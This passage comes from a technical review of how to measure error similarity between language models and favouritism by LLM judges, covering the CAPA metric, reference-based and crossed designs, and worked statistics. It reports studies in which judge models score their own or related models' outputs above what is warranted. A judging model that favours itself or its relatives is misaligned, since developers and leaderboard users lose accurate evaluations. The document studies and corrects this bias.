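However, the full version of CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. If a model answers yes/no questions with 80% accuracy and always puts 80% of its probability on its chosen answer, two identical copies of it have a CAPA of only about 0.26, because two answers drawn at random from those probabilities would often differ. If the copies put all their probability on the chosen answer, CAPA would be 1. When an API doesn't return probabilities, Goel and colleagues assign the chosen option a probability of 1, which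 makes the measure easier to interpret but discards information about near ties.

Neither CAPA nor error consistency is fully independent of accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that error consistency is undefined when both models are perfect and zero when only one is, regardless of the other's accuracy. The same is true of the simple form of CAPA. When strong models answer almost every question on a test correctly, the estimate depends on their few errors, so researchers need harder questions to compare the newest judges and candidates.

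### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard on MMLU-Pro and on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with others in its group. They compared only models from different developers, so similarity among one developer's models can't easily explain the results. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and this trend held in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and most Big-Bench Hard tasks.

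They also looked for other explanations. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data. It also appeared when they measured similarity with error consistency and the simple form of CAPA, so greater confidence alone doesn't explain it. But Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, showed no clear trend. This remains unexplained, because that measure doesn't correct for accuracy and should, if anything, make accurate models look more alike.

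Goel and colleagues tested whether a different architecture reduces similarity by comparing a Falcon model that used Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer, with ordinary transformers. Among the instruction-trained versions, the Mamba model had a CAPA of 0.11 with Falcon's own transformer, 0.07 with a Llama model and 0.06 with a Mistral model. The researchers concluded that architecture may matter less than training. But Falcon's transformer had a higher CAPA with the Llama and Mistral models, at 0.17 and 0.16, than the Mamba model did, so the change in architecture may have reduced similarity somewhat.

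Kim and colleagues independently found much the same trend. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on HELM, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, compared with 13%. On HELM, accuracy mattered more to this agreement than having the same developer. Their regression predicts that two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy will share a wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy.

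Shared errors are also common outside general knowledge tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

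Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, found the same trend in a task with no right answer. They asked 18 models to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, and compared each model's top fifth with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. They then subtracted the overlap expected from the sentences' position and length. The excess was 4.0% of the selected sentences for two readers, 5.6% for two models from 2024 and 17.8% for two models from 2026. Newer models were often larger too, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of size and date. The comparison also exaggerates the gap between models and readers, because the researchers used each model's top choices but a random sample of each reader's highlights. Treating both alike roughly halved the gap for one leading pair of models.

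The main challenge to this work is that CAPA's baseline assumes an independent model is as likely to fail on one question as on another. Suppose half of a test is so easy that two models get all of it right, and each independently gets 60% of the hard half right. Each has 80% accuracy, but with four options per question their CAPA is 0.15, even though they share nothing except the difficulty of the questions. Two weaker independent models that get 55% of the easy half and 25% of the hard half right would have a CAPA of 0.04. Difficulty alone could therefore make similarity appear to rise with capability.

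Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this objection on the HELM and Hugging Face data using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Once the baseline included difficulty, the excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had also checked for difficulty and found that CAPA was only slightly higher on the hardest questions. But they averaged over all capability levels, so their check doesn't show whether CAPA still rises with capability among equally hard questions.

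Adjusting for difficulty can also hide real similarity. If a family of models shares a weakness and no other models take the test, the analysis will classify the questions they miss as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between those models seemed to vanish, and it reappeared as they added other developers' models. On Hugging Face, which has a more varied set of models, they found two clusters that matched the models' origins better than their strengths in particular subjects. They conclude that some excess similarity is real among the Hugging Face models, but that the HELM data are inconclusive.

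There is strong evidence that capable models often fail on the same questions, but it is uncertain how much of this overlap exceeds what hard questions alone would produce. In a study of judges, CAPA is safer for ranking candidates by their similarity to one judge on one set of questions than for measuring absolute similarity. The researcher should also repeat the ranking with a baseline that accounts for question difficulty, estimated from a wide range of models.

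### Free text and the causes of agreement

Judges mostly grade free text, but Goel and colleagues built CAPA for multiple-choice questions. For short answers, they suggest checking whether the two models give the same text and setting expected agreement to the product of their accuracies, since independent models would rarely invent the same wrong answer. No such check works for essays, and Goel and colleagues leave measuring similarity in free text as an open problem. A study can still calculate CAPA on multiple-choice questions and use it to predict how a judge will grade essays, but this assumes that models with similar gaps in knowledge also write alike.

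Multiple choice can also hide questions that no model can solve, because some models will guess correctly. When Chen converted a set of graduate-level science questions from multiple choice to free response, there were 12.7% that every model tested got wrong. Pairwise measures can also underestimate how often all models fail together. In a pool of 67 models, all failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs.

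CAPA also doesn't show why two models agree. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which examines numerical estimates, lists three possible sources of shared error: knowledge from similar training text, features of the questions, and mistakes in the answer key. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the average error only slightly, so the key wasn't the main source, but the result doesn't distinguish between the other two.

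The cause of a shared error affects what a developer should do. If the answer key is wrong, both models may be right, in which case there is no bias to correct. If a question has a tempting wrong answer, most other judges will probably accept it too, so the developer needs a reference answer rather than a different judge. If the error comes from common training data, a judge trained on different data might catch it.

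## Testing for favouritism when an independent reference exists

CAPA and the other measures of resemblance show which candidates are similar to a judge, but not whether the judge scores them too generously. Researchers can test for this by comparing the judge's verdicts with an independent reference. Four studies have done so, and they differ mainly in how many explanations other than favouritism they rule out for a generous score.

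### Scores that rise with similarity

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges give models similar to themselves higher scores than those models' accuracy warrants. They used 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that a model can answer without seeing the options. Each of 39 candidates answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each candidate's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge, which measures how much the two agree beyond what their accuracy predicts. Nine judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. A candidate's score from each judge was the share of its answers that the judge marked right.

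Scores rose steeply with CAPA (average correlation 0.84). But good models tend to resemble good judges, and they also deserve higher scores. The researchers therefore calculated a partial correlation in three steps.

1. Predict each candidate's score from its accuracy, and keep the difference between the actual and predicted scores.
2. Predict each candidate's CAPA from its accuracy, and keep that difference too.
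3. Correlate the two sets of differences.

A positive result means that candidates more similar to the judge than their accuracy predicts also tend to get higher scores than their accuracy predicts. The result was positive for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 38 or 39 candidates per judge. The 95% confidence interval for Llama-3.3-70B, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 0.03 to 0.60.

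A regression gives the size of the effect. For the judge Qwen2.5-7B, it was:

score = 0.09 + 0.59 × CAPA + 0.51 × accuracy

Two candidates with 50% accuracy and CAPAs of 0.1 and 0.2 would therefore score about 40% and 46%. Across the nine judges, a 0.1 increase in CAPA was associated with a score 4 to 12 percentage points higher at the same accuracy.

Some of this extra credit may be deserved, because the equation uses multiple-choice accuracy while the judges graded free-form answers. Goel and colleagues separately gave five models the answer key and took a majority vote on each free-form answer. Most candidates did 5–10% worse than on multiple choice, but the chat-trained Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models did particularly well. A Qwen judge that scores a Qwen candidate above its multiple-choice accuracy could therefore be partly right. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers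 right but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple choice (51% against 41%). The multiple-choice gap probably makes that reversal look more unfair than it was.

### When the judge believes the same mistake

Without an answer key, a judge may mark a mistake as correct because it would have made the same one. For example, a judge that wrongly ranks Jupiter above Saturn in number of known moons will mark "Jupiter" correct no matter who wrote the answer.

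These shared errors could produce Goel and colleagues' result without any favouritism. Suppose two candidates each get 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the judge passes the wrong answers that match its own and fails the rest. If 20 of one candidate's wrong answers match the judge's and only 8 of the other's do, the first gets 12 more undeserved passes. CAPA also rises with the number of matching wrong answers, so it would predict the judge's scores almost automatically.

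The extra credit distorts a leaderboard just as much whether the judge is partial or ignorant, and in both cases the candidate gets it because it resembles the judge. But the remedies differ. Disguising who wrote an answer might help with a partial judge, while correcting an ignorant one requires the answer key or a judge with better knowledge of the subject.

The answer key showed that judges generally passed too many wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B did so mostly for stronger candidates, which were also more similar to it. Qwen may have shared these candidates' mistakes, or the mistakes may have been harder for any judge to spot. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they showed a correlation, not a cause. To test for a cause, an experiment would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which they call an open problem.

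### Human ratings as the reference

Many summaries and pieces of advice have no answer key, so Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families responded to 596 prompts, which made 5,364 outputs. Three trained people rated each output on six dimensions: completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. The same nine models then rated the outputs with the same instructions. The researchers fitted this equation:

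judge's score = constant + judge's leniency + *b* × human score + self-bias + family bias + dimension effect + noise

Each judge has its own leniency and slope *b*, which measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. The self-bias term applies only when a judge grades its own output, and the family term only when it grades another model from the same family. The researchers illustrate this with a simulated judge that has a slope of 0.8, a self-bias of 0.25 and no other effects. If people give the judge's output and another model's output 0.5 each, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40.

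The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B was significantly biased against its own outputs, especially on faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Family bias is therefore not universal, though the study included only two models each from the GPT, Llama and Mistral families.

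The effects were small but could change a ranking. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and a difference of 0.02, about the size of the observed self-bias, could separate GPT-4o from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These judges showed the strongest self-bias on logical correctness, where gaps in knowledge shared by writer and judge should have the most effect. A model that writes a false statement because it lacks the relevant knowledge will probably also accept that statement when grading. The regression can't separate this from favouritism, because both raise the judge's score above the human one.

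Human ratings also contain errors, and random errors can create apparent bias. Suppose a judge scores every output correctly, and its own outputs are truly 0.10 better than the rest. If half the variation in human scores among each model's outputs is noise, the fitted slope will be about 0.5. The regression will then count only 0.05 of the gap as quality and the other 0.05 as self-bias. If the judge's own outputs were worse than average, the same error would make it look too harsh on itself.

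Some of the results fit this pattern. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were strong models with positive self-bias, while Llama 3 8B was one of the two weakest and had negative self-bias. Agreement among the human raters was also low. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.28 across dimensions and reached 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness. But this scale can give low values when most outputs receive similar marks, and all three raters agreed 81% of the time. The regular raters' accuracy averaged 91% on 210 outputs that more experienced annotators also rated.

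Other checks suggest that noise isn't the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4o, also favoured its own outputs. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues removed the two weakest models' outputs, the estimates shrank slightly but remained significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results were similar when they controlled for length, and when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges in a model family they had left out of the comparison.

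Human raters can also make systematic errors. If they and the judge model both overrate confident prose, the regression will treat confidence as quality. If only the judge overrates it, and the judge's own outputs are confident, the regression will treat that preference as self-bias.

In November 2026, *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) extended the regression to diffusion language models, which fill in many words of a text at once instead of writing one after another. Three diffusion models and three ordinary ones graded one another's answers to 150 prompts. The study replaced the family term with one for whether the judge and the graded model were of the same type, and the human score with the average from the other five judges. Judges gave their own answers an average of 0.38 points extra on a 10-point scale. They showed no general preference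 for their own type, as the average effect was −0.07 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

DiffusionGemma, however, marked down the other diffusion models by 0.46 points. Family bias could contribute to this, because Google made DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4, one of the ordinary models in the comparison. If DiffusionGemma favours Gemma 4, diffusion models will look worse by contrast, and the regression has no family term to correct for it. This explanation is uncertain because Gemma 4 showed no matching pattern.

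### Wins that a judge hasn't earned

Averages can also hide bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, consider a judge that compares its own answer with another model's, where a reference shows which is better. A vote for its own answer is legitimate self-preference if that answer is better, and illegitimate self-preference if it is worse. The judge's net bias is how often it chooses itself minus how often it should:

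net bias = (1 − accuracy) × illegitimate rate − accuracy × (1 − legitimate rate)

Here accuracy is the share of contests in which the judge's own answer is better. The legitimate rate is how often the judge chooses its own answer in those contests, and the illegitimate rate is how often it does so in the others.

Suppose accuracy is 0.7, and the judge chooses itself with probability 0.8 when it should win and 0.4 when it should lose. The net bias is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.12 − 0.14 = −0.02. In 100 contests, the judge wrongly chooses itself 12 times and wrongly chooses its opponent 14 times. Its overall win rate is 68%, close to the correct 70%, so it appears only slightly biased against itself, although 26 of its verdicts are wrong. If a developer used these verdicts for training, the 12 errors in the judge's favour would reward worse answers.

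However, a high illegitimate rate doesn't prove favouritism, because a judge that chose at random would pick its own answer in half the cases where that answer was worse.

### Errors on criteria that a candidate fails

Pombal and colleagues used yes/no criteria to compare judges' errors on their own outputs with their errors on unrelated models' outputs. They had 12 models from five families grade one another, and considered only the criteria that a candidate had failed. A judge's false-pass rate is the share of these that it marks as met. Their measure of self-preference is a ratio:

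self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on its own outputs / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

A judge that is equally lenient towards everyone has a ratio of 1. Replacing the numerator with the false-pass rate on relatives' outputs gives a family ratio. The researchers calculated both on three tests. In IFEval, a program checks whether an output followed instructions such as avoiding commas. In LiveCodeBench, the criteria are 5,685 unit tests for 177 programming problems, and the judge has to predict whether a candidate's code passes. HealthBench has no known answers, so they used a majority vote of five large judges, one from each family. The results for six of the judges, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

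| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
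| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |

The IFEval evidence is weak for the best models because they failed so few criteria. GPT-5 failed 32 and passed itself on seven of them (22%), compared with 15% for unrelated models. On LiveCodeBench, it failed 337 unit tests and passed itself on 128 (38%), compared with 1.9% for unrelated models. The ratio of about 20 looks extreme because the rate for unrelated models is so low. Llama 4 Maverick passed itself on 78% of its failed tests, compared with 58% for unrelated models. Its ratio is only 1.34, but its gap is 20 percentage points, compared with 36 for GPT-5.

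Strong models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. GPT-oss-120B passed GPT-5's failed tests at 8.95 times the rate it passed unrelated models' failed tests, a higher ratio than for its own failures. This could be family bias, but GPT-5's faulty code may also have looked more convincing. Pombal and colleagues therefore sorted the code by how often the 12 judges had assessed it correctly. Among code that the judges got right 50–60% of the time, GPT-5's ratio was still 13.74, but GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.13, which is not significantly above 1.

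They also compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only the unit tests that both had failed. GPT-5's ratio was 5.45 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.14 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.33 against Qwen 3 235B. On HealthBench, the same comparisons gave ratios of 1.30 to 1.46. The difficulty of the test or criterion can't explain these gaps, although two programs can fail the same test even if one's bug is more obvious than the other's.

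Shared ignorance remains a plausible explanation even though a program supplied the right answers, because the judge was not told which tests the code had failed. GPT-5's faulty programs presumably came from errors in its reasoning, and it may repeat those errors when it predicts the result. A large ratio means that GPT-5 is an unreliable judge of its own code, but not necessarily that it would favour its own code over another program with the same bug.

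Ratios below 1 also need careful interpretation. As a judge, Llama 4 Maverick passed 17% of the HealthBench criteria that its own responses had failed, compared with 24% for responses from unrelated models, which suggests that it was stricter with itself. The ratio of these rates stayed at 0.71 when Pombal and colleagues compared Llama only with candidates of similar quality. But the same adjustment changed the ratio from 0.90 to 1.13 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 1.12 to 0.95 for Qwen 3 235B, so whether those two appear biased depends on the comparison group.

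The HealthBench reference is not fully independent either, since each family has a vote in it. When the researchers removed the judge's own family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. Removing one family still leaves any errors that the other judges share. On the IFEval and LiveCodeBench criteria that every candidate had failed, the five large judges wrongly passed the same ones more often than chance would predict, so their majority vote on HealthBench probably contains shared errors too.

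### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues tried to subtract the effect of the judge's ignorance directly. Their test applies to pairwise comparisons in which the judge's own answer is worse, and it has four steps.

1. Measure the probability that the judge chooses its own wrong answer over a reference model's right one.
2. Replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measure the probability that the judge chooses this substitute over the same right answer.
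3. Subtract the second probability from the first. If several substitutes are available, use their average.
4. Average the differences over all such questions, and test whether the result is greater than zero.

A judge that can't solve a problem should be about as easy to fool with another model's wrong answer as with its own, so any extra preference for its own answer should reflect something about that answer. The researchers applied this test to four earlier self-preference experiments, covering nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

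Individual judges varied widely:

| Judge | Task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over substitutes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-ended requests | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Coding | 25.8% | +10.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

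The tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B chose almost at random, regardless of whose answers it was judging. Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates of choosing its own wrong code before the adjustment, but the highest excess afterwards. The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions, including reductions of more than 100% for judges that preferred the substitutes. These offset the larger judges that kept a substantial bias, so the figure doesn't mean that a tenth of the bias remains for every judge. Some of the large effects are also based on few cases, such as 20 mathematics questions for Qwen2.5-72B.

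The subtraction measures favouritism accurately only to the extent that the two wrong answers are similar in quality. In mathematics both are wrong, but on open-ended tasks the reference shows only that both are worse than a third answer, and one may still be much better than the other. The news summaries substituted for GPT-4's own came from newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, so GPT-4 may have preferred them because they were better. Its result of −17.8 is therefore weak evidence that it undervalues its own summaries.

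The references for these tasks also came from language models. GPT-5 decided which summaries were better, although the judges under test were earlier GPT models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. For the open-ended requests, translations and truthfulness questions, Roytburg and colleagues took a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They describe these models as unrelated to the judges, but one judge was Gemma-2-9B, and Google developed both Gemma and Gemini. Any favouritism in these references would change which answers counted as worse.

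Using similar models as substitutes can hide similarity bias. Suppose a judge chooses unrelated models' wrong answers 30% of the time, similar models' wrong answers 40% and its own 45%. The excess is 15 points with unrelated substitutes but only 5 with similar ones, because the second subtraction also removes the 10 points due to resemblance. A small excess over similar substitutes could therefore mean either that the judge is fair or that it favours itself and similar models about equally.

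Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by excluding substitutes from the judge's own family, and the results barely changed. That rules out a large distortion from models in the same family, but a substitute can resemble the judge in ways that family labels don't capture. The method also selects for substitutes that resemble the judge, because a substitute has to fail the same question the judge failed.

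The most informative check used only substitutes with the same final wrong answer as the judge. A judge that chose its own version only because it believed the answer should choose both versions equally often. Averaged over mathematics, coding and general knowledge, eight of 11 judges chose their own version no more often than the substitute, as shared ignorance would predict. But Llama-3.3-70B chose its own version 13.5 percentage points more often, Qwen2.5-32B 11.8 points and Qwen2.5-72B 7.9 points. A mistaken belief about the answer can't explain these differences. These three large models may have favoured their own style of reasoning, or explained the wrong answer more persuasively than the other models did.

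A researcher could adapt this check to similarity bias by using two substitutes that give the same wrong answer, one from a model similar to the judge and one from a dissimilar model. If the judge preferred the similar model's version, the reason couldn't be a belief about which answer is correct. That version might still be explained more clearly, so unrelated judges would also need to compare the two.

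## Testing for favouritism when every judge grades every candidate

Without an answer key or human ratings, researchers can use a crossed design, in which every judge grades every candidate on the same prompts. The other judges' grades then serve as the reference score. Studies of figure skating similarly compare the marks that different judges give the same performance. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, cites his earlier finding that judges ranked skaters from their own country 0.45 standard deviations higher than other judges did.

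A single judge's verdicts can't reveal this kind of favouritism, however many there are. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for any fixed trait that a judge might reward, such as length. In their model, the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends on this sum:

(quality of A − quality of B) + *c* × (trait of A − trait of B) + position effect

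Here *c* is the extra credit for the trait. Suppose the trait is belonging to the judge's own family, scored 1 for relatives and 0 for others. If we raise *c* by 0.5 and lower the quality of every relative by 0.5, the model makes the same predictions, so we can't tell from the verdicts which version is true. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave Xu and colleagues no more information about the split between extra credit and quality. Adding a judge from another family helps, because a Qwen candidate is related to a Qwen judge but not to a Yi judge, and both judges grade the same answers.

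### Comparing judges on the same candidate

Awuni and colleagues applied this design in September 2026 to four open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied a judge and a candidate, but no model judged its own answers, so the study measures family bias rather than self-preference. Each of the four judges compared all six pairs of candidates on 194 prompts in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

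A candidate earns 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. A judge's support for a candidate is the candidate's average score over 582 contests (194 prompts against each of three opponents). The two candidates in each contest split one point, so a judge's support for the four candidates always adds up to 2.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Average support its judge gives the other candidates | Row comparison | Column comparison |
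|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.460 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.486 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.486 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.501 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

Qwen's judge gives Qwen 0.620, which leaves 1.380 for the other three candidates, an average of 0.460, so the row comparison is 0.160. The other judges give Qwen 0.544 on average, so the column comparison is only 0.076. For Yi, the row comparison is −0.004 and the column comparison is 0.076.

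The algebra shows why the row comparison fails. Every judge hands out the same total, so strictness drops out, and the support that a candidate gets from its own family's judge is 0.5 + *b* + γ, where *b* is the candidate's strength and γ its interaction with that judge. Strengths add up to zero across the candidates, as do the interactions in each row and column, so the other three average −*b*/3 and −γ/3. The two comparisons are therefore:

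row comparison = (*b* + γ) − (−*b*/3 − γ/3) = 4/3 × (*b* + γ)

column comparison = (*b* + γ) − (*b* − γ/3) = 4/3 × γ

Qwen and Yi have the same interaction, about 0.057. Qwen's candidate strength of 0.063 roughly doubles its row comparison, while Yi's candidate strength of −0.060 brings its row comparison close to zero. Across the four families, the row comparison had a correlation of 0.95 with a separate estimate of candidate strength.

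The average of the four column comparisons is 0.067, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.053 to 0.084. On average, a candidate got 55.1% of the available points from its own family's judge and 48.3% from the other judges.

The result for a single family still depends partly on the other judges. If Gemma's judge gives Gemma extra points, it has to take them from Qwen, Llama and Yi, whose own judges then seem to favour them more. If each judge takes these points equally from the other three families, each family's column comparison equals its own judge's favouritism plus a ninth of the other three judges' combined favouritism. Solving for all four judges' favouritism gives about 0.06 for Qwen and Yi and 0.07 for Gemma, but only 0.013 for Llama. Most of Llama's apparent family bias could therefore come from the other judges favouring their own families.

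### Separating favouritism from strictness in scores

When judges give scores, the column comparison no longer removes strictness, because a harsh judge can give everyone low marks. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete table in which five models grade one another on MT-Bench. GPT-5.2 gave its own answers 8.67 out of 10, 0.06 points below the average from the other four judges. It gave two similarly strong rivals much lower scores than the other judges did. Gemini 3 Flash received 8.20, compared with the others' 8.89, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a score of 7.91, compared with 8.79. These gaps of 0.69 and 0.88 points mean that GPT-5.2 gave itself an advantage of about 0.7 points relative to the two rivals, even though it scored itself slightly lower than the other judges did.

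This subtraction assumes that judges spread their scores equally widely. Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest candidate, gave all five candidates between 7.87 and 8.02. Compared with the other judges' averages, it scored itself 1.11 points higher and the other candidates 0.68 points lower, which implies an advantage of 1.8 points. Zhu and colleagues consider Qwen's high mark for itself consistent with self-preference. However, a judge that gives everyone about 8 will seem generous to the weakest candidate, whichever model that is.

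With only two judges, as in the Ash and Birch example, the subtraction also can't show which judge is responsible. In *GAUGE* (2026), a test of AI agents graded on a 7-point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and this gap was 0.75 points larger than the gap for other agents.

Ranks remove differences in how strictly judges score and how widely they spread their scores. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed the same answers. GPT-5.6 Terra's strict scoring concealed its preference for its own answers. It scored them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale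 of 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher.

A judge can't rank its own answers above first place, which limits how much bias this test can detect. Claude Opus 5 showed a bias of 0.97 positions, compared with 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the other judges already gave Opus's answers an average rank of about 2, so Opus could raise them by only about one position. The two figures therefore can't show that Opus is less biased than Sol.

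### Whether the extra support is deserved

Qwen's judge may give Qwen's answers extra support because it detects real merits that the other judges miss. Awuni and colleagues tried to test for this with human labels. Three researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. The study excluded one researcher, under rules set in advance, for reasons that included poor agreement with the others. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, and the researchers could match 248 of these to verdicts from all four judges.

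Awuni and colleagues then used a regression on the log-odds scale, where a coefficient of 0.3 turns an even contest into about 57 to 43. On the matched pairs, the family coefficient was 0.370 without the human label and 0.382 with it. They take this as evidence that quality doesn't explain the effect.

But the design would have produced nearly the same result whatever the human labels were. All four judges compared each pair, so the human label is the same for related and unrelated judges and can't explain why their verdicts differ. The same is true of the controls for answer length and overall candidate strength. A more informative test would check whether a related judge's extra votes go to answers that people also preferred.

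A crossed design also can't detect a preference that every judge shares, and it underestimates one that only some of them share. Zitzewitz found that when a skater had a compatriot on the panel, judges from other countries gave that skater higher marks too, possibly because of vote trading. Comparing the compatriot's marks with the other judges' marks therefore understated the skater's total advantage. Similarly, if the Yi judge had been trained on Qwen's outputs, it might also favour Qwen and make the Qwen judge's support for Qwen look less unusual.

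### Predictable text

Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each judge found the first 400 characters of each answer. Judges typically assigned each token a probability of about 1/2 in answers from their own family and 1/4 in the rest (perplexities of 2 and 4). They tended to prefer the more predictable answer. When the regression included this difference in predictability, the family coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The remaining effect was still statistically significant and would raise an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 53%.

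We can't conclude that predictability causes 61% of family bias, partly because a log-odds coefficient can change when a regression includes another variable, even one unrelated to the effect of interest. This property is called non-collapsibility. For example, suppose an unrelated judge supports a candidate in 20% of hard contests and 80% of easy ones, and a related judge doubles the odds in both, to give 33% and 89%. If hard and easy contests are equally common, the unrelated judge supports the candidate in 50% of all contests and the related judge in 61%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.57. The family coefficient is therefore 0.45 without contest difficulty in the regression and 0.69 with it, although difficulty is unrelated to family. *Making apples from oranges*, a statistical paper, warns that any attempt to measure a cause by adding it to such a model also picks up this effect.

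Non-collapsibility probably changed the figure only slightly here, because predictability had a fairly weak effect on the verdicts. A common cause is a more serious concern, since training on similar data could make a relative's text predictable and also lead the judge to favour the content that the relative tends to include. The coefficient would then fall even if the judge were responding only to content. Predictability might also reflect clarity, which deserves some credit. But 400 characters give only a rough measure of how familiar a long answer is, and a better measure might have reduced the coefficient further. To establish the cause, researchers would have to change an answer's predictability without changing its quality.

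Embedding similarity between the judge's and the candidate's text, a simpler measure of resemblance, did not predict support. This fits the earlier finding that embeddings miss much of what makes a model's style recognisable.

### Order effects

When the two answers changed places, 55.4% of the judges' verdicts in this study went to a different candidate. The reversal rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

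Random error alone can't push this rate above 50%. If a judge chooses the answer it prefers with probability *p* each time, regardless of the order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 42% when *p* is 0.7 and peaks at 50% when the judge chooses at random. If a judge instead ignores the content and chooses the first position with probability *q*, it names different candidates whenever it chooses the same position twice, which happens with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Gemma's rate of 78.8% matches a *q* of about 0.88.

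A rate below 50%, such as Llama's or Qwen's, could come from random error or from a weaker position effect. Repeating identical prompts can distinguish the two. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a test on political science data, 98.6% of 493 repeated comparisons kept the same winner, while changing the order reversed almost 9%, so random error accounted for few of those reversals.

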